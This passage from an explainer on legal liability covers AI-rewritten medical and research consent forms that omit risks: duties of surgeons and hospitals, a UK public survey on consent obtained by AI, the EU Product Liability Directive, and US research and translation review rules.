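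A risk can also be material because of something the doctor knows about the patient. Some of the Korean liver forms lost the information that certain conditions make a complication more likely. A surgeon treating a patient with one of those conditions has to tell her about the higher risk, whatever the form contains. Similarly, a surgeon who knows that a patient sings for a living has to tell her about a risk to her voice.

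In Britain, a different test applies when a form leaves out an alternative treatment. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the Supreme Court held that doctors may use the professional standard to decide which treatments are reasonable alternatives, but must then tell the patient about all of them. If a rewrite drops an alternative that the hospital's doctors had included, the hospital will find it difficult to argue that the alternative was unreasonable.

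### The surgeon and the hospital

The treating surgeon is the most obvious person to answer for the omission. Allen and colleagues note that the surgeon remains responsible even after delegating part of the consent process. A faulty form is a weak excuse, because the surgeon knows the operation's risks and could have read the form. In *Shinal v. Toms* (2017), Pennsylvania's highest court went further and held that a doctor had to give the information personally, so an assistant's explanation did not count. The state legislature later allowed doctors to delegate this task to certain other health professionals, but not to software.

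In Britain, patients of the public health service usually sue the body that employs the doctor, as Montgomery did. American courts have generally placed the duty to obtain consent on the doctor, not the hospital, although a hospital can be liable for its employees or for a duty it has taken on. If a hospital has a model rewrite a form and requires every surgeon to use it, a patient could argue that the hospital was careless in preparing the form. That argument is stronger than it would be for a blank form that each surgeon fills in, because the hospital chose the words that misled the patient.

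The hospital's best defence would be a record showing that someone competent had checked the rewritten form. *Digitalizing informed consent in healthcare* (Goldschmitt, Gleim and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 27 studies of digital consent tools, eight of them involving AI, and concluded that AI did not yet seem suitable without medical oversight. The review's search ended in June 2024, and today's models are much better, but a hospital that used a rewrite no clinician had reviewed would still struggle to show that it had acted reasonably.

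### What the public thinks of AI consent

Allen and colleagues tested whether people judge a consent process differently when AI conducts it. In November 2024 they surveyed UK adults, 376 of whom passed the attention and comprehension checks. Each participant read a conversation in which Robin, a patient who needed gallbladder surgery, discussed the operation's risks, benefits and alternatives. GPT-4 had written the conversation, but the researchers told each participant that Robin had spoken to the surgeon, a junior doctor or an AI app called Consent-GPT. The text was otherwise the same.

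Participants then rated three statements about whether Robin's consent was valid. Afterwards they imagined that a known complication had occurred despite careful surgery, and rated whether Robin would be justified in suing the hospital. They did this for one complication that had come up in the conversation and one that had not.

| | Surgeon | Junior doctor | Consent-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agreed that the consent was valid | 86% | 89% | 63% |
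| Somewhat agreed | 11% | 8% | 25% |
| Strongly agreed that they would be satisfied with the process | 89% | 82% | 45% |
| Suing justified, complication mentioned (median out of 100) | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Suing justified, complication not mentioned (median out of 100) | 75 | 71 | 81 |

Most participants accepted the AI consent process as valid, though with less conviction, and more than a third disagreed that they would be satisfied with it. Participants were somewhat more willing to support a lawsuit when the AI had obtained consent, but failure to mention the complication had a much larger effect. It raised median support for a lawsuit by 61 to 65 points in every group, and Allen and colleagues found no sign that the effect depended on who had conducted the conversation.

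The comparison was imperfect because Robin had two weeks of online access to the app but only ten minutes with a doctor on the morning of surgery. This should have favoured the app, so it can't easily explain the app's lower ratings.

Participants answered only about suing the hospital, so the survey can't show how people would divide the blame between the hospital, the surgeon and the software company. One participant wrote that if the AI had not told Robin, the hospital was at fault for using it. Participants also judged a case in which nobody had mentioned the complication. They might be more forgiving of a form that named the complication and called it "rare".

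### The software company

A patient usually has no contract with the company whose model rewrote the form. She could sue the company for negligence, but it would reply that the hospital had agreed to check the output. The hospital might recover some of its own losses from the company, depending on their contract.

Her position may soon be better in the EU. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. (A May 2026 correction changed the date from 9 December.) Under the national laws that implement it, manufacturers must compensate people for damage caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was not careless. The directive explicitly treats software as a product.

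The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. According to its recitals, the opening explanatory paragraphs, purely financial loss does not trigger liability. The singer could therefore claim for her facial weakness and the income she lost because of it, but a policyholder could not claim for a refused insurance payment.

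Several provisions would help the singer:

- The manufacturer can't exclude its liability to her by contract, so the usual disclaimer of accuracy would not block the claim.
- Its liability to her stays the same if the surgeon was also at fault for missing the error.
- A court can order it to disclose evidence if she first shows that her claim is plausible.
- If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court must presume one once she shows that it is likely.

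The hospital could count as the manufacturer if it built the tool for its own use or put its own name on a tool someone else built. Under the recitals, a publicly funded service can count as a commercial activity. A company that builds a commercial tool on a free open-source model is liable for defects in that model, even if the model's developers are not.

### Can a misleading text be a defective product?

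The singer would still have to show that the directive covers software whose only defect is in the text it produced. The recital that lists AI systems as products also excludes information, such as the content of media files and e-books.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, had already made this distinction under the old 1985 directive. An Austrian newspaper recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. As reuschlaw's *Advocate General at the ECJ* explains, the newspaper told readers to leave it on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic skin reaction. The court held in *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) that the article was not a defective product. *Newspaper advice that causes damage is not covered*, a commentary on the case, explains that the court considered the advice unrelated to the printed newspaper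 as an object.

One wrong unit had made the treatment sixty times too long, the kind of error a rewrite can introduce. A printed consent form is much like the newspaper, so the form itself is almost certainly not a defective product.

The directive's exclusion for information fits the rewritten form better than the tool that produced it. An e-book's content exists before anyone buys it, while a rewriting tool produces new text each time it runs, and its maker sells faithful text. The recital describes software as capable of causing damage "through its execution", which fits a program that deletes a warning as it runs. If the exclusion covered everything a model writes, nobody could hold a chatbot's maker liable under the directive for a dangerous answer.

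The company could answer that the singer, like the newspaper's reader, acted on words, and that words are information whether a person or a program wrote them. The mention of AI systems would still have a purpose if all text counted as information, because many such systems control machines or medical devices.

The singer's argument seems slightly better, at least against a company that sells a tool specifically for consent forms. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts have to consider how the maker presents it, how people will foreseeably use it and what its intended users need. Patients can reasonably expect a tool sold for consent forms to keep serious risks in the form, but they can expect less of a general chatbot that a hospital employee happened to use.

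Comparing the source text with the rewrite would show the missing risk at once, so this defect should be easier to prove than most software faults. But if the company had sold the tool only for first drafts, a court could decide that the hospital's checking was at fault.

The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims about AI. Stanciuc reported in October 2026 that members of the European Parliament were split over whether to bring such rules back (*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

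### Forms for medical research

In the United States, an ethics board (institutional review board) has to approve the consent form for most federally funded studies and for trials that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Ordinary surgical consent forms don't need this approval. Researchers can't change an approved form without the board's agreement, except to remove an immediate danger to participants. They therefore need approval for a plain-language rewrite, even if it keeps every fact.

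The rewrite must also keep the elements listed in 45 CFR 46.116 for federally funded research and in 21 CFR 50.25 for FDA-regulated trials. Both lists include the study's purpose, length, and procedures, any reasonably foreseeable risks or discomforts, and alternative treatments. If the research involves more than minimal risk, the form must explain whether participants can get compensation or treatment for an injury. It must also state that taking part is voluntary.

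For many clinical trials, the FDA's rule requires the consent form to include a prescribed statement about the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov, word for word. If a model simplified that statement, the form would violate the rule.

Both sets of rules also forbid wording that waives, or appears to waive, participants' legal rights. A model might rewrite "The university has no programme to pay for research injuries" as "You cannot get money from the university if you are injured." The rewrite seems to take away the right to sue, when the original is only about the lack of a payment programme.

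A board that receives a rewrite may have trouble spotting such changes. Tracked changes work well for small edits, but they mark the whole page when a model has reworded every sentence. The researchers could instead submit the old and new wording of each required element side by side. The board should also be wary of letting a single member approve the rewrite as a minor change, even if the researchers consider it stylistic, as the committee that replaced "shall" in Rule 56 did.

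If a study coordinator pastes the approved form into a chatbot and gives the explanation to participants as a companion text, the participants receive consent information that the board has never seen. A participant who asks a chatbot to explain the form breaks no rule, but the researchers will not know what she read.

Neither regulation distinguishes between forms written by people and those written by models, so the same requirements apply to both. But *Informed Consent in AI-Augmented Dentistry and Dental Research* (Mihut, Cristache and colleagues, 2026) describes official guidance on AI transparency, liability and documentation as fragmented or incomplete. Most of the 30 sources reviewed in the paper offered concepts or ethical arguments rather than data about patients.

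Participants generally can't sue directly for a breach of the federal consent rules, but state courts may use the rules to decide what researchers owed them. In *Grimes v. Kennedy Krieger Institute* (2001), Maryland's highest court held that a research consent form can sometimes be a contract. A promise that a model added to such a form might therefore bind the institution.

### The rule on machine translation

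One US health regulation already requires a person to check some machine-written text. Under eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, the official online text of section 92.201, a qualified human translator must review a machine translation in any of three situations:

- The text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access.
- Accuracy is essential.
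- The source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

A surgical consent form would normally meet all three conditions. The rule covers health programmes that receive federal funding, including clinical research.

The rule is still in force. In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the wider regulation, but only to the extent that they expanded sex discrimination to include gender identity. The government confirmed in the Federal Register (2026) that the other provisions still apply. Enforcement could weaken, though, because in July 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2026) announced that it was ending liability under a related civil rights law for policies that have unequal effects without any intent to discriminate.

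The rule in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) almost certainly does not cover rewriting English as plainer English. Its definitions describe machine translation as working "between various languages". The rule protects people whose main language is not English, and a qualified translator must know English and at least one other language. Knowing a second language would not help someone check whether a plain English form had kept the risk of facial weakness.

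The reasons for the rule apply equally to rewriting. A patient who can't understand the original form can't check the simpler one against it, whichever language the original is in. The regulation requires translators to be able to work "without changes, omissions, or additions", and that standard would suit rewrites too. A hospital could adopt the same policy for rewrites, with a clinician as the reviewer.

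Disability law comes closer to covering plain language. *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a December letter to providers from the HHS Office for Civil Rights, lists plain-language explanations among the free aids they must offer, according to a summary by the American Hospital Association (AHA). A hospital may therefore have to give some patients a simpler explanation without being specifically required to have a person check one that a model wrote. Its communication with disabled patients would still have to be effective, and an explanation that omitted a serious risk would be hard to call effective.

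A hospital can follow the translation rule and still give patients a misleading form. Suppose a model simplifies the English form and drops the word "permanent", and a second program translates the result into Spanish. The human translator compares the Spanish with the simplified English, finds no error and approves it. The translator would need the original form to catch the omission.
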